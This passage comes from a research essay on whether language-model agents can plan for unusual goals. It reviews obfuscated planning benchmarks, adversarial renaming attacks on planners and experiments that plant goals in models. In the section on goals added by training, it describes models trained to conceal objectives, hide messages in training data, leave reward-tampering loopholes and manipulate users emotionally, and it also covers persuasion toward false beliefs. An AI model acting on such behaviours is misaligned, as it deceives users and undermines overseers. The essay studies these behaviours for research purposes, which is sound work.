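4. The program collects the answers, and the model uses them to produce a result.

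The test tasks were 2 to 64 times longer than the training tasks. For the longest tasks, the training documents had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the test documents had two to four million. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones. With the Recursive Language Model, performance on the short and long tasks rose together. A program that labels 20 pieces of text can label 200 in the same way without making any single call to the model harder.

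Zhang and colleagues also changed the subject of the task. In one experiment, they trained the model to find texts with a similar writing style and tested it on finding similar mathematics problems. In another, they trained it on opinions in tweets and tested it on errors in transcripts from language models. The Recursive Language Model again transferred best. Harnesses that could run programs but not call further models did well when a program alone could solve the task, but poorly when every piece of text needed a judgement.

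This is close to the claim about unprecedented goals on a small scale, since the overall task is new but each part resembles something the model can already do. But the tests used new tasks with the same structure as the old ones. Learning to split documents and rank the pieces does not mean a model has learned how to divide up the work of running a workshop.

The harness also doesn't remove the need for training. Zhang and colleagues built simplified practice environments, with mock tools and calls, to teach a 27-billion-parameter model to work in the harness. On eight difficult long-document tests, the trained model did 26.9% better on average than the original in the same harness and used about half as many tokens.

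### Size, training and outside structure

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in training. In experiments by He et al., Yuan et al. and Sun et al., models that practised skills separately usually failed to combine them. Practising combinations usually made models better at new ones, though researchers disagree somewhat about whether the models needed worked examples first.

The harness results are better than those of the same model working alone because outside structure reduces how much the model has to keep track of. Small models failed on branch-merge problems because they had too much to keep track of. A harness can't help a model that fails at the individual calls. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on the parts was similarly high in training and testing wherever they could measure it.

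The effect of model size is less clear. He and colleagues found the same pattern at four, seven and eight billion parameters, but this range is narrow and the best current models are probably much larger. In Liu and colleagues' tests with plain examples, scores rose from 49.6% for the smallest version of Llama 2 to 80.8% for the largest. In the original Llama family, however, the version with 65 billion parameters did slightly worse than the one with 30 billion. None of the experiments comparing single-step with whole-task training used a very large model. Developers also train current agents on long coding tasks, so these agents may combine skills better than a small model that has practised only single steps.

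In *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora point out that people often conflate longer tasks with new combinations of skills. Many of the tests by He and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues mainly make familiar kinds of task longer. The functions that Yuan and colleagues paired for the first time are a better model of a strange goal, because such a goal may need an unusual plan of ordinary length.

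### Forty familiar steps and three hard ones

Even an agent that combines skills perfectly can fail at a plan with a few difficult steps. Suppose a plan has 40 familiar steps, each with a 99.5% chance of success, and three goal-specific steps with an 80% chance each. The numbers are invented. If the steps are independent and the plan needs all of them, its chance of success is

0.995⁴⁰ × 0.8³ ≈ 0.818 × 0.512 ≈ 0.42

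If all 43 steps were familiar, the plan's chance of success would be 0.995⁴³ ≈ 0.81. The three hard steps make up only 7% of the plan but reduce that chance by almost half.

If the agent can always tell whether a hard step has worked and can retry a failed step once, the step fails only if both attempts fail. Its chance of success is then 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the plan's is 0.818 × 0.96³ ≈ 0.72. A second retry would raise the plan's chance to about 0.80, nearly the same as for the familiar plan.

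| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 43 familiar steps | 81% |
| 40 familiar and three hard steps | 42% |
| The same, with one retry and a check that catches half the failures | 56% |
| The same, with one retry and a reliable check | 72% |
| The same, with two retries and a reliable check | 80% |

This calculation assumes that a step is as easy within the plan as on its own, which was not true for the models that practised single steps. If each hard step comes between two familiar ones, the plan has six unfamiliar handovers. If each handover has a 5% chance of going wrong, the plan's chance of success drops from 42% to 31%. With a reliable check and one retry on each hard step, it drops from 72% to 53%.

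The calculation also assumes that the second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. This is reasonable if the first failed because of bad luck, such as an air bubble in the glass. If the agent doesn't know how to cool small spheres, it will probably crack the second batch as well, unless it learns something from the first.

The agent has a reliable check when it can compare a result with something other than its own opinion before later steps depend on that result. The glass-sphere agent can weigh a sphere before counting it, and a failure wastes two grams of glass. It has no such check on whether customers will want marbles next year, although the decision to rent a workshop may depend on that.

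Asking the model to check its own work is a poorer substitute. Sun and colleagues examined wrong answers to the easiest problems in their benchmark and found that in about 38% of them, the model had first reached the right answer and then changed it. If a check rejects good and bad results at the same rate, the success rate stays at 80% no matter how many times the agent retries. Checking can also interfere with the task. When He and colleagues required their models to report intermediate results in a fixed format, the final answers got worse.

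For an undocumented-means goal, checking the result may be easier than finding the step that produces it. Cameras could show whether the oaks had dropped their last leaves together, but each retry would take a year. An agent with an inexpressible goal can check its results reliably only if it can consult whatever defines the goal, such as the random network that scores its images.

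## Planning tests with the familiar words removed

A language model can look good at planning because it has learned which words usually go together. "Pick up the key" comes before "open the door" in so many texts that a model could order the two without working out what either action does. These patterns are less useful for an unprecedented goal, since few texts list the steps in the order the goal requires. Researchers can measure how much a model depends on familiar words by removing them and leaving the problem otherwise unchanged.

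### One task in three vocabularies

A formal planning task has three parts:

- an initial state, i.e. a list of the facts that are true at the start;
- a set of actions, each with preconditions (facts that must be true before the agent can take it) and effects (facts that it makes true or false);
- goal conditions, the facts that must be true at the end.

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it and the goal conditions hold at the end. A program can check both. Researchers usually write planning tasks in a formal language called PDDL. One file gives the rules of the domain, and another gives the objects, the initial state and the goal.

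The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which one hand stacks blocks into towers. Obfuscation consistently replaces each name with another but leaves the structure of the problem unchanged. The table shows one Blocksworld action in three versions that Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave to models in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The last column shows only the first five characters of each random string.

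| | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up a | Attack a | u64y1 a |
| Needs | a is clear, a is on the table, the hand is empty | Province a, Planet a, Harmony | tv30k a, af9ts a, cql4o |
| Makes true | The hand is holding a | Pain a | a46zh a |

Suppose block b is on block c, and the goal is to put c on b. The plan is to unstack b from c, put b down, pick up c and stack it on b. In the second vocabulary, the goal is that c craves b, and the plan is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. A classical planner, a program that searches through possible actions, does equally well with either version because its search doesn't use the meanings of names.

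Presumably nobody has ever had the goal of making c crave b, so the test compares a strange-looking goal with an ordinary one that takes the same steps. This is close to the standard of competence required for the claim about unprecedented goals. The comparison is harsh because the test removes familiar words, whereas an agent making glass spheres would still have "furnace" and "balance" to help it.

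### Mystery Blocksworld

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the version with misleading words, called Mystery Blocksworld after an older "Mystery" domain by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems, and a version of it trained to follow instructions solved seven. GPT-4 later solved 206 with ordinary names, 26 with misleading ones, and 12 with random strings, according to *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests. *PlanBench* concludes that GPT-4's success at ordinary Blocksworld probably came from matching patterns rather than reasoning.

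Using larger models made little difference. In the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, the largest Llama 3.1 model solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, the best result among conventional language models, but none of these models reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 reached only 10% even when the prompt translated every term back into blocks and hands. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer, and its safety filter rated the request as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words such as "attack" and "pain".

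The first large improvement came with OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of problems with ordinary words, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. In a second domain, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that its score fell from 94% to 52% when the familiar words were removed. Long plans were even harder for it than strange names. With ordinary names, it solved only about 24% of larger Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps.

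Strange names also made o1-preview worse at judging whether a goal was possible. It recognised 27% of impossible problems when they used ordinary names and 16% when they used random strings. It also wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable random-string problems impossible. An agent with an unprecedented goal could similarly pursue something impossible or give up on something it could have achieved.

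### Familiar words with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did roughly the opposite by keeping the familiar words and changing a rule. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. They made 11 such tasks, which they called counterfactual. To check that a model understood the new rule, they also gave it an easier question, such as which number comes next in base 9. The table shows some of GPT-4's scores, in per cent, when it was prompted to think step by step.

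| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Easier question about the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers (base 10, then base 9) | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predict what a program does (lists start at 0, then at 1) | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal (knights and bishops swapped) | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Complete a set of three cards (different rule for the number on them) | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

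Of these, the card game is the closest to a goal with an odd criterion. GPT-4 could nearly always tell whether three given cards passed the new test, but it was much worse at finding a card that would make a set of three pass. Similarly, an agent might correctly check that a sphere has a prime weight and still plan badly when trying to make one.

GPT-4 usually did better when the changed rule was itself fairly common. It scored 74% in base 16, which programmers use, compared with 57% in base 11. Including 16 worked examples in the prompt also raised its score in base 9 to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues concluded that models partly reason and partly recite. They acknowledge that some of the changed tasks may be harder. All the models they tested date from 2023 or earlier.

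### Three hundred and sixty new tasks

A more varied test of recent models produced different results. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models could not have seen the answers. These tasks are much harder than the older ones. The original Blocksworld problems had at most five blocks, while the new ones had up to 477, and some of the known plans exceeded 1,000 steps.

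Each model received the rules, the task, two examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A separate program checked every plan, so a plausible plan with one impossible step counted as a failure. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues gave the same tasks to three classical planners, each with 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task. They then replaced every action, fact and object name with a random string and repeated the test.

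| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | None |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | None |
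| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | None |

Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore solved almost as many disguised tasks as the best planner did. Each model tried each task only once, so exactly how much the disguise lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks with disguised names than with ordinary ones (39 against 35), probably by chance.

A model might also do well by recognizing the original domain even with the familiar words removed. The Gemini models show their reasoning, so Corrêa and colleagues could check whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this. It consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four.

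| Domain | What the agent does | Recognised in disguise? | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Stacks blocks | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Paints floor tiles with robots | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes onto targets | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Delivers packages | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | Makes sandwiches for children with allergies | No | 44 | 40 |
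| Miconic | Runs a lift | No | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collects samples and images on a planet | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | Collects spanners and tightens nuts | No | 45 | 44 |

With the familiar words removed, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks in the domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in those it did not (134, down from 141). So recognition can't explain most of its success.

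Recognising the domains may still have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the four domains it recognised, GPT-5 lost 41% of the tasks it had solved with ordinary names, compared with 17% in the other four. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% in the first four and 24% in the others. Obfuscation therefore seems to do the most harm in the first four domains, and Gemini 3.1 Pro might have lost more tasks there if it hadn't recognised them.

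Gemini 3.1 Pro reached goals in the four domains it didn't recognise, apparently without first finding a human description of those goals. This is only weak evidence that an AI could pursue an inexpressible goal, because a description did exist and the rules stated exactly how to bring about each goal condition.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on tasks disguised with strange names, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. An agent that pays for computing time or has a deadline could therefore do worse at a strange task even if it would eventually find a plan.

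### Weaker models and more difficult names

Not all recent results are this good. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an openly available model with 72 billion parameters, on 40 Blocksworld problems in which gradually larger shares of the actions and facts were renamed.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
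| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

With so few problems, small differences between rows mean little. The 95% confidence intervals for the first and last rows are 52–80% and 26–55%, so the size of the overall drop is also uncertain. The model never refused to answer, and the additional failures came from malformed actions or actions whose preconditions didn't hold.

These problems were much smaller than those of Corrêa and colleagues, with at most eight blocks and ten necessary steps, so their difficulty doesn't explain why Qwen did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model itself and the space it had for reasoning are more likely explanations. Debnath and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, about 3% of the limit that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached. GPT-4.1 failed all the disguised tasks and GPT-5 did much better, which also suggests that training for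 long reasoning matters a great deal, though these models differ in other ways too.

Strong reasoning models can still fail if someone chooses the names to make them fail. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent such names:

1. The small model proposes a new name for every action, object and fact in a task.
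2. A larger model tries to plan with these names.
3. The small model gets a higher reward if the plan fails, and also if the new names are far in meaning from the old ones.
4. Reinforcement learning makes names like the successful ones more likely.

A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution. The table shows the first-attempt success rates of two reasoning models, in per cent.

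| Task | Model | Ordinary names | Random English words | Names chosen to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 94 | 29 |
| | o4-mini | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 73 | 14 |
| | o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 16 |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| | o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 40 |

The names worked on o4-mini even though the training had used a different model. However, these names are close to worst cases. An unprecedented goal doesn't normally come with words chosen to confuse, so the column for random words is probably a better guide to how these two models would handle unfamiliar language. Obadinma and Zhu didn't test Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear how well it would perform with the same names.

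DeepSeek-R1 did better when a program checked its plans and described the errors, and it had three rounds to get each plan right. With the hardest names, its success rate rose from 33% to 76% in Blocksworld and from 29% to 74% in the task of going to an object, but only from 14% to 27% in unlocking a door.

Obadinma and Zhu also asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess the plain meaning of each difficult name. It recovered most of them, and it planned well once the task was rewritten with its guesses. GPT-4 had solved only 10% of Mystery Blocksworld even when given a correct translation. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore interpret the names and could plan, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. Developers could make an agent translate first, but this wouldn't help with an inexpressible goal, which has no faithful translation.

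### Planning in advance and planning while acting

In the tests so far, a model mostly writes a whole plan before anything happens. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compared this with planning while acting. The team wrote 50 tasks in five domains, including two new domains about managing computer servers and hospital beds. Forty of the tasks had a solution.

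In the offline version, the model read the rules and wrote a complete plan. In the online version, it used tools to look up the rules, inspect the current state and take one action at a time. The attempt ended if the model tried an action whose preconditions weren't met, because such an action might do damage in a real hospital or server room.

GPT-4o had the best result in both versions, scoring 77.5% offline after reasoning step by step and 40% online. Unfamiliar words can't explain this difference, because both versions had random strings in the object names and kept the actions' meaningful names.

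The online version is no harder in principle, because an agent can look up the whole task with four tool calls, write the same plan as it would offline and then carry it out. The agents had enough calls to do this. But they inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and they never inspected it in 58% of the attempts in which they took any action. About two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

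A model that doesn't look at the current state has to work it out for itself, and it makes mistakes when it does. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave models the formal rules of 35 games and asked for the exact position after a move. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 95.6% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B about 31%. If its errors were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro would follow a sequence of 20 moves correctly about 41% of the time (0.956²⁰).

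Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models that weren't trained for long reasoning: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Their results therefore don't conflict with those of Corrêa and colleagues, and current agents may do much better online. But the results show that a model can act less well than its ability to write a plan suggests, even when the goal is ordinary.

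### Rules that nobody supplies

Together, these results support the composition premise for the best models tested. These models no longer rely mainly on familiar words to plan, although such words still reduce the effort needed and prevent some errors. The older view that a language model can only reproduce familiar plans was reasonable for GPT-4 but doesn't fit Gemini 3.1 Pro.

However, obfuscation changes only a problem's names and keeps its structure, so a model given a disguised delivery task may have practised many others like it. An unprecedented goal could require steps to fit together in a way that no ordinary goal does. Testing whether a model can plan for such a goal requires changing what the agent is trying to achieve, as experiments with unusual goals in familiar settings do.

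The tests also bypass the documentation premise, because the model receives every action, precondition and effect in writing. No such list exists for a glass workshop. If the glass-sphere agent wrote its own list of rules and left out the one about cooling slowly, it might plan to take a sphere out of the furnace and weigh it at once. The plan would be valid according to the list, but the sphere would crack. A program that checked the plan against the same list would not catch the mistake.

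Real agents lack the complete rules that the tests provide, so familiar words are useful to them. An agent that knows it is handling glass can guess that sudden cooling is dangerous, even if nobody has told it so. It would have no reason to suspect any danger if obfuscation had replaced "glass" with "tv30k".

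## Experiments that give language models unusual goals

Giving a model an unusual goal in a familiar setting is a more direct test than renaming the actions in a planning problem. Renaming makes the goal look strange without changing what the agent has to do. Researchers have given models unusual goals through training or instructions.

### Goals added by training

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the supposed errors of a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The language model's objective was therefore to score well, whether or not its answers were good. People also write to please examiners, so this is at most an odd-criterion goal, and only the particular errors make it odd. Marks and colleagues also trained the language model to conceal the objective, but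 three of four teams of investigators found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). We can't infer from this how well the model pursued the objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They taught Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious AI called PRISM-4, using one of two kinds of training text:

- 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour;
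- 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

All the behaviours rely on abilities that a language model already has. Four of the stranger ones are:

| Planted behaviour | Ordinary ability it uses |
|---|---|
| Gets increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects | Arguing for a moral position |
| Hides messages about AI welfare in what it believes is synthetic training data | Writing data and encoding text as numbers |
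| Leaves loopholes in reward functions that would let an AI tamper with its reward | Programming |
| Secretly tries to make the user emotionally attached to it | Friendly conversation |

Every trained model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. The result for the documents is more interesting because they mainly describe what PRISM-4 does instead of giving the model practice at doing it. A model that reads about hidden messages still has to notice when someone is asking for synthetic data and then encode a message in it. This roughly fits the claim that a model can pursue an unprecedented goal by learning a small new part and using skills it already has for the rest.

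Most of these behaviours are closer to habits than to goals. A model can defend the dignity of a chair in one paragraph, without a plan. Making a user attached is more like a goal because it requires steering a conversation towards an outcome, but many people have had that goal. Comparing each model with the original Llama also shows only that the training worked. An experiment to test whether an odd goal makes a model less competent would have to compare, for example, defending chairs with defending hospital patients.

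A planted behaviour may also be unreliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models, with Qwen3-14B as the control. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts chosen to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase over the control had to be above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. This is compatible with the results for Llama, which is a much larger model and was tested less strictly, but it means we shouldn't assume that a planted goal governs what a model does.

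The game Make Me Say comes closer to a real goal. One player, the manipulator, has to get the other to say a particular word, such as "ring", in ordinary conversation. The manipulator may not say the word or reveal the aim, and loses if the other player can guess the word afterwards. People play games like this, but hardly anyone wants to hear strangers say "ring" for its own sake. The manipulator can still use familiar means, such as asking about weddings, telephones or boxing.

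OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 succeeded in 72% of its games against another model. That is a good result for such an arbitrary goal, but there is no ordinary goal to compare it with. A suitable one might be getting the other player to mention where they grew up, again without asking directly.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, studied how small a change can give a model this goal. They kept the weights of Gemma-2-27B fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts what the existing weights do. The smallest adapter changes one matrix in one layer. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, it would contain 8,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in the matrix.

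Bozoukov and colleagues then asked the trained models questions such as which word they wanted the user to say. With the smallest adapter, 66% of answers reflected the trained goal when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring". A much larger adapter raised these to 72% and 68%. So giving a model a strange goal may require changing very little of it, which fits the idea that only the goal is new. But these figures measure how well the models described their goals, and a model might describe its goal correctly and still be bad at achieving it.

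Researchers can also give a model a goal in the form of a formula. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on one of two utility functions for economic games, one purely self-interested and the other with an added moral concern. Before this training, GPT-4o cooperated more than people did in all three games, and it behaved much the same when the payoffs changed. How well this habit works would depend on whether the scoring rule rewards cooperation. An agent can therefore look competent at ordinary goals while paying little attention to what the goal is.

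### Games with the winning rule reversed

*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) makes the most carefully matched comparison. It tested 14 models that accept both images and text on the final positions of four games: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes. Each model had to say who had won or lost, under either the usual rule or its reverse. In reversed Reversi, for example, the player with fewer pieces wins. The boards were the same in both conditions, so only the criterion of success changed.

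Alam also varied how the prompt described the result. In some prompts, he replaced "winner" and "loser" with the meaningless tags KAP and POM, so that the player with fewer pieces was KAP. In others, he used the same tags but added that KAP meant a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Words for the result | Reasoning before answering? | Usual rule | Reversed rule |
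|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser | No | 67.1 | 52.5 |
| Meaningless tags | No | 65.4 | 63.1 |
| Tags defined as favourable and unfavourable | No | 66.2 | 53.5 |
| Winner and loser | Yes | 85.0 | 74.1 |
| Meaningless tags | Yes | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| Tags defined as favourable and unfavourable | Yes | 85.5 | 77.3 |

There are only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Without reasoning, the models did hardly better than that under the reversed rule, and some did much worse. Molmo2-4B scored 22.2% on reversed Reversi, which means it usually named the player who would have won an ordinary game.

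The meaningless tags nearly closed the gap, although the rule was logically the same. The models therefore had trouble calling the player with fewer pieces the winner, not working out which player that was. In the obfuscated planning tests, by contrast, models did worse without familiar words. Both results make sense if familiar words help when their usual associations suit the task and hurt when they don't. Someone instructing the glass-sphere agent might do better to call a two-gram sphere "type K" than "a good marble", since most good marbles are bigger.

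The reversed rule also hurt newer models. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 fell from 88.0% to 76.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that did better with the reversed rule, at 71.7% compared with 66.8%. Alam also found that training a model on one rule made it worse at the other, while training on both helped more broadly. So practice at an ordinary goal can interfere with an odd one, at least when the odd goal is its exact reverse. Prime weight isn't the reverse of anything a glassmaker normally wants, so the interference may be weaker for that goal.

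Alam's models only judged finished games, which is a different task from playing under a reversed rule. How much the reversal changes play depends on the game. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several piles. Whoever takes the last stone wins in the usual version and loses in the misère version. The right moves are the same in both until a move would leave only piles of one stone. A winning player then leaves an even number of such piles in ordinary Nim and an odd number in misère Nim.

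A small change in the goal can leave nearly all of an agent's skill useful in one game but make much of it harmful in another. In ordinary Nim with piles of 1, 1 and 5 stones, the winning move is to take all five stones from the large pile, leaving two single stones. In misère Nim, it is to take four, leaving three single stones, so that the opponent has to take the last one. Every earlier move could have been the same in both games. In reversed tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a player who has learned to line up three symbols has to avoid doing so throughout the game.

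*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) has models play misère Nim from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones, a position the second player can always win. People have played and analysed misère Nim for a long time, so a model could have read how to win. Success would therefore be better evidence that a model can follow a less common rule than that it can pursue an unprecedented goal.

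Games with new rules avoid this problem, but they are hard to match with ordinary games. *TTT-Bench* (2025) tests reasoning models on four games similar to tic-tac-toe. Depending on the game, QwQ-32B, an openly available model, found the right move 63% to 98% of the time when that move won the game, and 37% to 82% of the time when it created two threats at once. The rules change both what counts as winning and which patterns a player has to look for, so we can't use these differences to measure how much an unusual criterion for winning matters.

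Changing the objective can also change how much a model learns from practice. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) trained a model by having it negotiate with itself. Under a strictly competitive objective, in which one player's gain was the other's loss, the model did not improve. It learned to propose the other player's share instead of its own, and in preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without an agreement. Beating the other side is an ordinary goal in a negotiation. The training failed because few games produced a useful reward, and the model could get those rewards with a strategy that worked only against itself. A failure after training on an unusual goal could have the same cause.

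A similar problem affects comparisons between goals in a single environment. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), agents had to act so that someone would come to believe a claim, which was true in some tasks and false in others. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about 0.16 times those with a true one. If it succeeded at 90% of true-belief tasks, it would succeed at about 59% of false-belief tasks. Creating a false belief is harder because the agent has to keep the person from seeing the truth. Both goals are familiar to people, so changing the goal can sharply reduce success even when the new goal isn't unprecedented.

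### Skills that models have but don't use

An agent with a strange goal might fail because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't fully use the skills it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that separates these:

goal-directedness = (R_actual − R_random)/(R_capable − R_random)

R_actual is the agent's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_capable is the average result of an agent that has the same relevant skills and uses them fully. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as its skills allow, even if that isn't very well, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

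In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three, four or five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues estimate R_capable in three steps:

1. They ask the model only to find the height of a single block, and record its errors.
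2. They simulate an agent that makes errors of this size for every block.
3. The simulated agent stacks the two blocks that it believes are tallest, and they record the height of its tower.

With five blocks, a random tower is 15 centimetres high on average. If the simulated agent averaged 17.3 and the model averaged 16.5, the model's goal-directedness would be 1.5/2.3, or about 0.65.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. The longer text of the larger tasks didn't explain the decline. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but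 didn't close it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1.

All the goals in these tests were ordinary, so we can't tell from the results whether models use their skills less for strange goals. The results do show why a low success rate at a strange goal would be weak evidence that the strangeness caused it. We would need to know whether the same model used its skills more fully for an ordinary goal. The tested models are also old by now, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's responses.

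Later agents also often fail to use information they find. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) tested agents in environments that contained complete solutions to their tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, in over 90% of attempts they read that a command would return the full solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for information they expect and neglect the rest. Some agents may also have learned to avoid anything that looks like cheating, which would make these results a poor measure of their curiosity.

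If Engländer and colleagues are right, agents will probably have more trouble with odd goals than with ordinary ones. An odd goal can make unusual opportunities valuable. For example, a jewellery supplier might be selling off two-gram glass beads. No guide to running a workshop would recommend buying them, and an agent that only looks up the price of sand and gas would miss the offer.

The opposite error is to pursue a familiar subgoal that serves no purpose. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked its way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key.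 In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without the key (71.4% compared with 75.5%), but with 100 pairs of runs, that difference could be due to chance.

People rarely mention a key in a story or game unless it opens something, so the model's tendency to pursue it is understandable. Money is even more strongly associated with usefulness, which could keep the glass-sphere agent selling marbles for longer than its goal requires.

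A model may also hold back on purpose. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) includes questions about an AI with robot bodies whose task is to make as many paperclips as possible. The model favoured using reasonable resources rather than taking over the world's economy, even in questions where human survival supposedly depended on the takeover. *SciFi-Benchmark* suggests that this may indicate a problem with the orthogonality thesis. That seems too strong, because the model was giving advice about somebody's order, and a sensible reader assumes that an order for paperclips has limits. Still, experiments on competence should use harmless goals, because otherwise researchers may mistake restraint for lack of skill.

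### An experiment that changes only the goal

The existing studies compare their goals with quite different things:

| Work | Goal | Kind of goal | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 planted behaviours | Some odd-criterion, many familiar | The same model without the training |
| Bozoukov and colleagues | Getting someone to say a word | Odd-criterion | Smaller and larger adapters |
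| Alam | Judging games by reversed rules | Odd-criterion | The usual rules on the same boards |
| *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* | Creating a false belief | Familiar | Creating a true belief |
| Everitt and colleagues | Building towers | Familiar | The same model's separate skills |
| Arghal and colleagues | Reaching a square | Familiar | The same grid without a key |

Of these studies, only Alam's compares an odd criterion with an ordinary one on the same material, and its models don't have to act. None gives an agent an odd goal and an equally difficult ordinary goal in the same environment, and it is unclear whether any other study has. The following design is therefore a proposal.

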